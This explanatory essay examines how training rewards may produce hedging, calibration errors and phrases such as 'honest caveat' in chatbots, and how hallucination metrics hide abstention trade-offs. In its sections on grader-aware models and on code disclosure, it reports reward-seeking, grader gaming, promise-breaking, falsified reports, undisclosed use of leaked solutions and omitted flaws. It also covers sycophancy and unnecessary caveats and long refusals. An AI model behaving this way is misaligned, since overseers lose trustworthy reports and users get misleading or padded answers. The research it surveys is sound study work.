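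For right answers the effect reverses. An advantage of +1 gives each token of a 100-token answer four times as much reinforcement as each token of a 400-token answer, so training favours stopping early. If length had nothing to do with correctness and the model had no sign of which answers were going wrong, the two effects would roughly cancel. When the text so far suggests that an answer is wrong, they don't cancel, and the rule teaches the model to keep writing.

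The same arithmetic applies to caveats. The bare guess about the library in Marrowby, "It opened in 1923", is about six tokens long, so a penalty of 1 puts about 0.17 on each token, including the wrong date. Wrapping the guess in caveats adds about sixty tokens, which reduces the penalty on the date to about 0.015, so training discourages the false date less than a tenth as strongly. Training would also reinforce a correct date less, so caveats protect the model's guesses only where those guesses are usually wrong, which is also where caveats are most likely to appear.

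The remedy is to divide by the same number for every response, such as the maximum length allowed in training. If that number is 400, each token of a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.0025 whether the answer is short or long, so stopping early no longer brings a larger penalty per token. A variant called Dr. GRPO does this. Verma credits the work on Dr. GRPO with finding and removing the length-inflation bias.

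A developer could tell the explanations apart by training the same model twice with the same honesty reward, once with each way of dividing, and counting the caveats. If most of them disappear under the fixed divisor, the honesty reward was not the main cause. Without average reply lengths, the experiments with ternary rewards can't show which explanation is right.

### The same answer with a higher confidence score

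Graders reward certainty as well as length, which discourages hedging. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies from a dataset that records which reply in each pair is better. They added a stated confidence score to each reply, chosen at random from either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3, and included a prompt explaining the scale. In the cleanest comparison, the two replies were identical except for the score.

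All the reward models the researchers tested favoured the high-confidence copy to varying degrees, whether the reply was good or bad. When the researchers gave the better reply a low confidence score and the worse reply a high one, the models picked the worse reply much more often than before. The bias was weaker without the prompt explaining the scale, but it didn't go away.

Leng and colleagues point out that data for training reward models rarely contain confidence scores. The graders can't have learned to favour high scores directly from people choosing "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2". They probably learned to favour replies that sound sure, because people choose those, and then applied the same preference to numerical scores.

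To see what this does to a model, Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, under several rewards. The table shows results on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the model's average confidence, calculated by adding calibration error to accuracy. This calculation assumes the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

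| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41% | 0.46 | 87% |
| Ordinary grader, no confidence requests | 47% | 0.43 | 89% |
| Ordinary grader, some confidence requests | 44% | 0.55 | 99% |
| Retrained grader | 47% | 0.40 | 87% |
| Adjusted reward | 45% | 0.35 | 79% |

The third row is the most informative because a quarter of the single-turn prompts in that run asked the model to state its confidence, so the grader's preference for high confidence scores could affect training. The trained model was almost entirely certain of its answers but got more than half of them wrong. On GSM8K, answering without any working, it was right 10.5 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.895. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to 1, so it must have claimed full confidence almost every time.

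Ordinary training without confidence requests did much less harm. Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration, but for Llama3-8B calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, largely because the model answered more questions correctly.

The last two rows show that changing the reward changes the behaviour. For the retrained grader, the researchers continued its training on copies of the same reply, so that it would score high confidence above low on good replies and the reverse on bad ones. The adjusted reward instead removes the confidence line, scores what is left, and compares that score r with a running average r̄:

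$$r' = r + 2\,(r - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the model says it is 90 per cent sure, a reply that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 and one that scores 1 below loses 0.8. Both methods teach a model to be confident where the grader approves of the reply, so they will reward confidence in a false date if the grader can't tell that it is false.

### A hedged right answer against a confident wrong one

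People seldom ask a chatbot for a confidence score, so ordinary hedges matter more. Fein and colleagues gave their five graders each answer in two versions, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a grader should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer last.

The next table shows results averaged over four question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The last column shows the drop in the grader's accuracy at picking the right answer over the wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

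| Grader | Hedged wrong answer beat plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beat plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 34% | 40% | 9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 31 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 23 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27 |

Averaged over all five, the hedged right answer scored higher than the confident wrong one only 44 per cent of the time, and the hedge lowered accuracy by about 23 points. The newer graders are better at recognising right answers, but they mark hedges down more than the old one does. A hedge is most useful to a reader when the answer is wrong, yet the graders nearly always scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged one. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the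 hedged wrong answer higher 63 per cent of the time.

The penalty also depended little on whether the grader could answer the question. When the four newer graders got a mathematics problem wrong, they still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version more than 99 per cent of the time.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging without retraining the grader. They averaged the grader's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, then subtracted the part of its activations that lay along the difference between the two averages before it produced a score. The accuracy lost to hedging dropped to between −4 and 2 points, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 per cent. So the penalty seems to be mostly separate from the grader's ability to tell good replies from bad ones. Correcting one bias this way sometimes increases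 another.

These tests used a single hedge in one-sentence answers. A "probably" in the middle of a long reply may lower the score much less. Fein and colleagues also didn't train any models on these graders, so the tests show in which direction the reward would move a model, but not how far.

### Sounding candid and sure at once

A model trained only on graders like these should hedge less as training continues. Yet Bakhshi found more performed hesitancy in language models' essays than in people's. If general graders penalise hedges, the hedging must have another source. This could be a separate reward for honesty or calibration, written instructions, or examples the model learned to imitate, like the lists of doubtful claims in Wu and colleagues' training answers.

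A developer who uses both kinds of grader creates conflicting incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general grader subtracts 0.4 for a hedge and an honesty grader adds 0.5 for any sign of candour. "Probably 1923" then gains 0.1 overall. "To be upfront, it opened in 1923" gains 0.5, if the honesty grader counts the opening phrase as candour and the general grader doesn't treat it as a hedge. The second reply sounds honest and confident, but it tells the reader less because it leaves out the uncertainty about the date.

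This is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither study tested it. It depends on the honesty grader accepting a phrase in place of information, which a claim checker wouldn't do. There is also no measurement here of how general graders score honesty markers. They might mark them down as padding or misclassify them as hedges. Leng and colleagues' method would test this easily, by adding "to be honest" to one of two identical replies and comparing the grader's scores.

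### Models that reason about their grader

So far we have assumed only that reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more probable. But some models also reason about what a grader is likely to check, which could help them learn more quickly what it scores highly.

Anthropic read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 produced during training and found examples of the model apparently considering what a grader would want. In one, an early snapshot of the model had to schedule a social media post for a business. It asked itself "what if the grader checks" for a signature, then listed what the grader probably wanted and ticked off each item. The prompt didn't mention grading, though the very detailed instructions and a bare computer with one usable application may have been a hint. In another example, the model chose between two equally valid settings partly because one seemed "more defensible/readable".

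This concerns Anthropic because it suggests the model was putting the appearance of success ahead of success. Anthropic saw no clear cases of similar overt reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models had. A related case involved a version of the model without its usual safeguards. When two requirements conflicted in a dangerous-capability test, it favoured the one a grader could easily check because it reasoned that the grader probably couldn't verify the other.

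A model's written reasoning may leave some of this out, so Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activations. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the activations at fifty random tokens in each. A tool turned these into short English descriptions, and a Claude model judged whether any of them concerned a grader. In about 5 per cent of episodes at least one did, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. A second check for signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader flagged 0.5 per cent of all episodes.

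Anthropic doesn't treat these figures as precise. Fifty tokens is a small part of an episode, so the true rate could be higher. The automated judges also make mistakes, and the 5 per cent is an average over training that may not describe the released model.

In another experiment in the same system card, Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns linked to awareness of being tested in an earlier snapshot of the model, then ran it through 200 simulated scenarios. The model deceived users and left out important facts more often. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being tested makes the model modestly more honest and forthcoming. But the intervention also degraded the model's writing, and suppressing unrelated patterns had a smaller effect in the same direction, so some of the change probably comes from damage to the model.

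*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader cause its behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking looks the same as following the developers' intentions when the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers created cases where the two conflict.

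Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they couldn't finish without a certain file-editing tool, and they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

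The models were snapshots from the training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The 87 per cent is close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

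Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed much less. To check the method, they applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

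All the o3 evidence comes from one training run, and the snapshots are not the model OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed more than beliefs about the grader. On the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its starting rate, probably because both contained a lot of material about honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more reliable than either copy's rate alone.

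Neither Anthropic nor Højmark and colleagues counted honesty markers, caveats or self-description. Anthropic's examples of overt reasoning come from computer tasks, and the o3 experiments measured code style, broken promises and falsified reports. A model that has learned its grader rewards candour might keep more promises, talk more about being honest, or both, and these results don't show which. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this directly, with one set of documents about a grader that rewards phrases such as "honest caveat" and another about a grader that marks them down.

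## Phrases such as "honest caveat": how common they are and what may cause them

Many Claude users dislike how often it stresses its own honesty, with phrases such as "honest caveat", "my honest take" and "genuinely". Gizmodo's *Claude Got an Honesty Upgrade* reported some discontent after Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 to flag uncertainty more often, but users had complained about "genuinely" before that. If rewarding honesty makes models talk about honesty, the effect should appear in these phrases.

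### Deleting the phrase

One way to test a phrase is to delete it and see what the reader loses. The sentences in this table are invented.

| With the phrase | Without it | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Honest caveat: I didn't run the tests." | "I didn't run the tests." | Nothing |
| "I want to flag that the two totals differ." | "The two totals differ." | Nothing |
| "I have to be honest: I don't know." | "I don't know." | Nothing |
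| "My honest take is that plan B is better." | "Plan B is better." | The sign that this is an opinion |
| "This is a genuinely hard problem." | "This is a hard problem." | A little emphasis |

"I think" would mark an opinion just as well as a phrase such as "my honest opinion". "Genuinely" does add emphasis, but the emphasis weakens if the model uses the word for every problem. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) sorts Claude's verbal habits by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to say as much as necessary and no more. By that standard most such phrases are unnecessary, because listeners normally assume that a speaker is being honest.

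The caveats in the first three rows are useful, even though their labels aren't. According to benzible, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, "honest" in the output of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, usually means that the model took a shortcut or skipped a requirement. If that is generally true, a programmer could search a long report for the word to find these admissions. A plain heading such as "Not done" would make them easier to find.

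Sometimes the caveat is unnecessary too. In *Annoying AI tell that seems to have spiked recently*, u/veryslowclapper complains of unsolicited "honest caveats" from Claude Code where there was no need to hedge. *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (Horn, 2026) describes a similar habit in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Opus 5.5, for example, rejected the literal version of a claim and then called a weaker version "plausible and worth taking seriously". Horn sees this kind of reply constantly and finds that it has little to do with whether the claim is true. Because it contains no honesty marker, a count of phrases would miss it, and the count could fall if a model stopped writing "honest caveat" but kept adding the caveats.

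### How often models use them

*AI Tells* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, is probably the largest count of phrases by model version. Graphite gave ten models the same fixed prompt and compared their articles with human-written web articles on the same 9,974 topics. A "tell" was any word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model used at least twice as often as the human writers did, and often enough overall. Opus 5.5 had 2,548 tells, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5 and 3,746 for Opus 4.

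*Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that "is genuinely", a phrase containing an honesty word, was 26 times as common in Opus 5's articles as in those of Opus 5.5. The ratio doesn't show how common the phrase was, because it would be the same for 26 uses against 1 as for 2,600 against 100. Articles are also a poor place to look for "honest caveat", since a model writing one isn't admitting to skipped tests or advising a user.

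GPT-6 Astra used the hedge "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Opus 5.5. Graphite describes Astra as qualifying its claims more, while Claude uses more superlatives. Hedges and honesty markers should therefore be counted separately.

Graphite did not establish why any of these habits changed. Its chief AI officer, Gregory Druck, suspects that developers test for the best-known signs of AI writing and try to remove them. Em-dash use fell by about 99 per cent between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which fits his suspicion. If Anthropic also targeted "genuinely", the word's decline is no evidence of what made it common.

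A word can spread just as suddenly. Jadhav cites one user's count of "load-bearing", another word Claude's users complain about, which rose from 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 to 12.0 in Opus 4.7. One user's count is weak evidence that the increase was 24-fold, but Jadhav thinks the number of complaints leaves no doubt that use of the word jumped. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for "honest caveat". The closest evidence is u/veryslowclapper's comparison of Google results for the phrase over different periods, which found a recent spike. But Google's totals are rough estimates, and posts complaining about the phrase also raise them.

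*The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, April 2026) seemed to fill this gap, but its numbers were later withdrawn. The paper defined a verbal tic as a formulaic expression that a model uses disproportionately often, whatever the context. It reported tests of eight models on 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese, with 160,000 replies in total. Its index combined the share of replies containing a tic with measures of flattery, repetition and limited vocabulary. Reported scores ranged from 0.295 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.590 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 near the bottom at 0.317.

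The version of 1 October 2026 reviews other people's evidence and states that no new model responses were collected. The April figures are therefore a poor basis for any conclusion. They were also inconsistent, since the text gave Claude the lowest flattery score, 0.312, while the table gave DeepSeek 0.298. The list of hedges included "It's important to note that" and "To be fair", neither of which lowers the certainty of a claim, so the totals could not have separated hedges from honesty markers.

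The October version is more useful for its advice on counting. Wu and colleagues point out that the share of replies containing a phrase and its rate per thousand words measure different things. Suppose one model writes 500-word replies and uses "honest caveat" once in 10 per cent of them, while another writes 1,000-word replies and uses it once in 15 per cent. The phrase appears in a larger share of the second model's replies, but its rate per thousand words is lower (0.15 compared with 0.20).

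They also propose counting only the unnecessary uses. For a phrase p and N replies,

$$U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in reply } i\} \times A_i$$

where A_i is 1 if a human judge finds at least one use in reply i unnecessary or inappropriate, and 0 otherwise. If 20 of 100 replies contain "honest caveat" and judges object to it in 14, the phrase has an incidence of 20 per cent and an unwarranted incidence of 14 per cent. For honesty markers the judges would need to decide whether they were objecting to the label or to the caveat after it.

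### How one reward spread goblins

OpenAI has traced one verbal tic, unrelated to honesty, to a reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase continued in later models and was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of all replies but contained 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as other replies.

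The instructions accounted for only part of this. OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers that mentioned the creatures. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions increased with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

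Reusing model-written text then probably strengthened the habit. Developers often train a new version of a model to imitate answers written by an earlier one. If those answers contain the tic, the new model learns it by imitation as well, produces it more often and adds more examples of it to later training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5, which used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

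OpenAI didn't train a second copy of the model without the reward, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may not have favoured the word itself. But the case shows how rewarding a broad quality can make a model use a particular word more often, even in conversations where the reward never applied. A reward for candour could similarly make a model use "honest" more often.

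### Pleasing a grader or steering the next sentence

Most explanations of the honesty markers come from users on forums such as LessWrong. These users have observed the phrases, but they are guessing at the causes because they can't see how Anthropic trains its models. Wu and colleagues treat shared complaints of this kind as a reason to run a test, but not as a way to estimate how common a habit is.

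A common explanation is that the phrases persuade a grader that the model is telling the truth. The model doesn't have to intend this, although some models do reason about their graders. Replies containing "honest" only have to score slightly higher on average. If the explanation is right, a grader should prefer a reply with the phrase to the same reply without it, and the phrase should spread fastest where the grader can't check the facts and has to rely on tone.

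The hedging penalty that Fein and colleagues found counts only slightly against this, because they tested general-purpose graders and "honest caveat" isn't a hedge.

Others suggest that the phrase prompts the model itself to be candid. Each token depends on the ones before it, so writing "honest" could make a candid sentence more likely to follow. Researchers could test this without any training by blocking the phrases while the model writes and counting how many skipped tests and other shortcuts it still admits to. If the admissions disappear, the phrases are useful; otherwise they probably make little difference. Models that reason before replying may well have decided to admit something before they write the phrase, in which case it would have little effect.

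The same mechanism could also produce needless caveats. After the words "Honest caveat:", the most probable continuation is a caveat, whether or not the answer needs one. If a model had learned to open paragraphs this way, we would expect its users to make complaints like u/veryslowclapper's. Researchers could measure how often this happens by inserting the phrase at random points and asking judges to rate what follows.

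### Awkward moments and flattery

People tend to say "honestly" when they have some reason not to be honest. Someone might say "honestly, I preferred your first draft", but probably wouldn't say "honestly, water boils at 100 degrees". Some users think models have picked up this pattern from human writing, so that the word marks moments when their training favours a more pleasing answer. Benzible's observation fits this explanation, since a model that has skipped part of a task could get a better score by hiding the omission.

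If this account is right, honesty markers should be common in criticism, bad news and admissions of failure, and rare in answers to plain factual questions. Users do report them where there is nothing awkward to say, but people are more likely to remember and post about the absurd cases. Testing the account would require counting the markers across different kinds of request.

A related explanation is that training over-corrected against flattery. In July 2025 Claude Code asked a user whether to delete some code, and when the user typed "Yes please" it replied "You're absolutely right!" The phrase became notorious. On 29 September Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it had trained the model against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Jadhav writes that by the new year people were complaining about other words, but can't prove that the new model was the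 reason.

Horn guesses that reflexive caveats come partly from training models not to flatter, which might teach them to display independence through phrases like "my honest take" and small objections to whatever the user says. Horn's other possible causes are an attempt to seem sophisticated and a reward for caveats in general. In the April version of their paper, Wu and colleagues similarly guessed that Claude's training suppressed open flattery but encouraged a "thoughtful" persona that used phrases like "I have to be honest".

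If this is right, honesty markers should appear mostly where the model disagrees with the user. One user's small test suggests otherwise. The user asked Claude to choose between two options, saying they suspected one was better, and then asked again, naming the other. Both times, Claude's "honest opinion" matched the user's stated suspicion. This is one anecdote, but it shows that the phrase can also accompany flattery.

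### Words from the constitution and from other models

Anthropic trains Claude using its constitution, a long document that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. One forum user counted 46 uses of "genuine" and "genuinely" in the version published in January 2026, and suggested that Claude picked up the word from it. If another model grades replies by how well they fit the document, it might give slightly higher scores to replies that sound like the document.

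Some users object that they noticed "genuinely" in Sonnet 4.5, before the document's publication in January. But Anthropic trained models on earlier versions, so the publication date doesn't rule out an influence. Another user extracted a shorter version from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and nobody outside the company knows which models learned from which text. An earlier Claude could also have influenced the document's wording, if Anthropic used it to help with the draft.

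cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, gives a reason to doubt both directions. To cmart, the constitution reads like the work of a seasoned blogger and nothing like Claude, with its short, punchy sentences. So Claude probably didn't get its whole style from the document, and if it helped to write it, the traces are well hidden. A model could still have borrowed a few words.

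A better test uses a forum user's list of words that are unusually frequent in the constitution, which includes "broadly", "wellbeing", "latitude" and "legitimate" as well as "genuinely". If Claude simply copies the constitution's vocabulary, it should overuse all of these words. Users don't seem to complain about the others, but those may just be less noticeable. Anyone with a large sample of Claude's replies could check. Copying would also be a poor explanation for the 26-fold fall in "is genuinely", unless Anthropic had changed the document or targeted the word.

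Models may also pick up these phrases by imitating other models' text. cmart says that models even mildly distilled from Claude, meaning trained on its output, sound like it, and gives the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an example. This is one reader's impression, without counts, but it matches what OpenAI found in its own data and could explain why some users also see "genuinely" in models from other companies. Imitation can only spread a phrase that some model already uses, so it is compatible with every other explanation here. It also makes the original cause harder to find, because a phrase may persist long after a developer has dropped the reward that started it.

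### Training with and without an honesty reward

There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same model with and without an honesty reward and counts these phrases. The necessary experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would start from one small model and train copies of it under five rewards:

1. a general quality reward alone, as the baseline;
2. the same reward with a penalty for false claims, which a checker compares with outside sources;
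3. the general reward plus a language model judge that scores candour, with instructions that use the words "honest" and "genuine";
4. the same judge, with instructions that avoid those words;
5. the general reward with a penalty for agreeing with users' mistakes.

They would run each of these from two starting points, one trained on imitation examples that contain honesty markers and one trained on the same examples with the markers deleted. Dividing the reward by a fixed number of tokens in every run would remove one cause of longer answers. The results would distinguish between most of the explanations.

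| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The false-claim penalty produces more phrases than the baseline | Punishing fabrication is enough to cause them |
| Only the candour judge produces more | The phrases work by persuading a grader |
| The judge's original instructions produce more than the reworded ones | The model picks up the vocabulary of its guidelines |
| The penalty for agreement produces more | Over-correction against flattery |
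| Runs with markers in the imitation examples produce more under every reward | Training text carries the habit from model to model |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The size of each effect would then matter more than whether it exists, particularly if a penalty for false claims added a few phrases and the candour judge added many.

Collecting enough replies would be easy. If honesty markers appeared in 2 per cent of replies under one reward and 4 per cent under another, about 1,140 replies from each model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Variation between training runs is a bigger problem. The candid-sounding phrase a model ends up using most may depend on which ones happen to appear in the first high-scoring answers, so "honest caveat" might become common in one run and "to be upfront" in another.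 The researchers would need several runs for each reward and a list of phrases broad enough to include both.

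## Errors and abstentions in released models, 2025 to 2026

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. Companies reveal little about the rewards they use to train their chatbots, but some publish how often a new model answers factual questions wrongly and how often it declines to answer. Each release changes many things at once, so the effect of any one reward can't be isolated from these figures. It is still possible to tell from them whether errors fell because the model got more questions right or because it answered fewer, although the most quoted measures tend not to separate the two.

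### Two models with the same net score

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and declines to answer 20. Model B gets 35 right and 15 wrong, and declines to answer 50.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct ÷ all questions | 50% | 35% |
| Incorrect rate | Wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 15% |
| Error rate when answering | Wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 37.5% | 30% |
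| Net score | Correct − wrong | 20 | 20 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 60% | 23% |

The last measure is the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test's 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong, partial and declined answers. The rate is meant to measure how often a model makes something up when it doesn't have the right answer.

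The two models could have the same knowledge. If Model B guessed on 30 of the questions it declined and was right on half of them, its results would match Model A's. Its net score wouldn't change, because an error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds.

The hallucination rate can also improve when a model becomes less useful. Suppose Model A started declining ten questions that it now answers correctly. It would have 40 right, 30 wrong and 30 declined, and its rate would fall from 60 to 50 per cent, although it made just as many errors. If it instead learned the answers to ten questions it now declines, its rate would rise to 75 per cent. A model that knows very little can therefore get an excellent rate by declining nearly every question. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

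If a new model has a better hallucination rate, readers also need its accuracy or net score to work out what changed.

### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Anthropic says it trains Claude to answer when it is confident, decline when it isn't, and avoid inventing facts or sources or claiming abilities it doesn't have. The company doesn't disclose the reward, the grader or the penalty for an error, so outsiders can't calculate how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than declining.

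One change in Opus 4.8 was that Anthropic dropped the training in business skills and dealing with hostile agents that it had given Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. Without it, Opus 4.8 didn't repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct in a simulated vending business, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. Some of the improvement in honesty may therefore have come from removing a harmful reward rather than adding a new one for candour.

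Anthropic measured factual errors with four tests and gave the models no web search:

- 100Q-Hard is an internal set of difficult questions written by people.
- SimpleQA Verified is Google's revision of SimpleQA.
- AA-Omniscience covers the 42 topics described above.
- ECLeKTic, also from Google, takes facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, then asks about them in the other eleven as well.

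Opus 4.8 had the lowest incorrect rate of six Claude models on all four tests. Anthropic attributes this mainly to abstention rather than to a larger number of correct answers. On net score, Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience and ECLeKTic and slightly worse on the other two, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

If wrong answers fall and the net score stays the same, correct answers must fall by the same number. So Opus 4.8 lost roughly one correct answer for each error it avoided, and in net terms about half of its extra abstentions replaced answers that Opus 4.7 would have got right. The share was lower, at 12 to 22 per cent, for the small models that Wei and colleagues trained with a ternary reward. But the always-answering models in that comparison got about half or more of their answers wrong, so even careless abstention would have removed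 many errors. A stronger model has fewer errors to remove, and its doubtful answers are more often correct.

A model that gives up one correct answer to avoid one error gains nothing if the penalty for an error is 1 point, but gains 2 points if the penalty is 3.

Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given to only a few organisations, had the highest net score on all four tests because it gave more correct answers, not fewer wrong ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the model's results, puts its accuracy at about 70 per cent on both SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience.

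Opus 4.8 also did very well on two tests where the right response was to reject a false premise or admit not knowing. In the first, Anthropic asked about something that doesn't exist, both directly ("Does X exist?") and in a question that assumed it did ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passed only if it rejected the false premise both times, and Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate. The second test asked for the exact command to run a program that did not appear in the training data. Opus 4.8 nearly always admitted that it didn't know, and Anthropic reports a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7. These tests show that the model invents less, but they can't detect over-abstention, because a model never misses a correct answer by declining.

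### Flaws in its own code

In its launch post for Opus 4.8, Anthropic called honesty one of the model's most prominent improvements. It said the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in code it had written go unmentioned.

The figure probably comes from a test in the system card. Anthropic gave each model the record of a coding session in which something had gone wrong, such as a failing test, a missing feature or a design decision made without approval. It then asked the model to summarise the work. The request didn't mention problems, and one version praised the work. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems in 3.7 per cent of cases, against 27.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. That is more than a sevenfold drop, though Anthropic calls it fivefold. Anthropic had inserted these sessions into the conversation, so the models were reporting on code they had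 not written. The sessions were also shorter than many of the real ones in which such omissions occur.

As with a missing attachment, the problem is visible in the model's input, and the model can mention it without giving up a correct answer. An honest summary should be longer, though, because admitting a failure takes at least one extra sentence.

However, every session in the test contained a problem, so a model that put a warning in every summary could get a perfect score. To detect that, Anthropic would have to include sessions without problems and count the false alarms.

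Disclosure in one setting also doesn't guarantee it in another. In a later test, Anthropic left the solution to a coding task in the files and checked whether models admitted to using it. Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, used the solution without saying so 70.1 per cent of the time. The rate for Opus 4.8 was lower, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

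### Longer refusals and "a little asterisk"

Anthropic's policy experts noticed that Opus 4.8 wrote longer and more elaborate replies than Opus 4.7, especially when it refused. It tended to acknowledge the request, explain its reasoning at length and then suggest a safer alternative, sometimes straying from what the user had asked.

In one test, a user wanted software to infer people's religion and ideology from their social media posts, first for "predictive threat assessment" and then for marketing. The model replied that "a new label on the same artifact isn't a new request", which adequately explains the refusal. It added that it would "have thought less of my own consistency" if the word "marketing" had changed its answer, a remark that only describes the model itself.

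The experts saw the same habit in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where replies were longer and more roundabout than before. Someone in a crisis needs a short reply and a clear route to human help. Anthropic strengthened the standing instructions for its claude.ai chatbot to tell the model to keep replies and caveats concise unless the user wants more depth. It reports that this reduced each of the problems it had found in mental health conversations. Developers who use the model without those instructions get the original behaviour.

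Some users complained within days. Gizmodo quoted one Reddit user who wrote that every response now came with "a little asterisk" and "I miss when it was just wrong sometimes". Another called the model "really vehement and wordy". Others approved, including one who wrote that "we should always be heading towards maximal truth". The critics didn't seem to be in the majority, though a handful of Reddit posts is too small a sample to tell.

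More abstention, longer refusals and complaints about caveats all arrived with the same release, but this timing is fairly weak evidence that honesty training made models wordy. The long refusals concerned dangerous requests, not gaps in knowledge, so a change in safety training may have caused them. Users had also just read that the model would flag uncertainty more often, so they were more likely to notice caveats. On coding tasks, Opus 4.8 used about as many tokens at its default setting as Opus 4.7 did. Nobody seems to have counted the caveats in both models' replies to the same prompts.

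Anthropic's own evaluation did not reflect the complaints about Opus 4.8's unnecessary caveats. As part of a check on how well its models follow their constitution, Anthropic had Opus 4.7 score about 1,000 simulated conversations with each of four models on 15 qualities, including whether the model recognizes that caution has downsides. Opus 4.8 came first or statistically tied for first on all 15. Either the caveats are less common than the complaints suggest, or a Claude grader doesn't mark them down as an annoyed user would. If the second is true and Anthropic used similar graders in training, the reward would not discourage unnecessary caveats.

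### Later Claude models answer more

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, less than two weeks later. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, reports that Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for both net score and accuracy, but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

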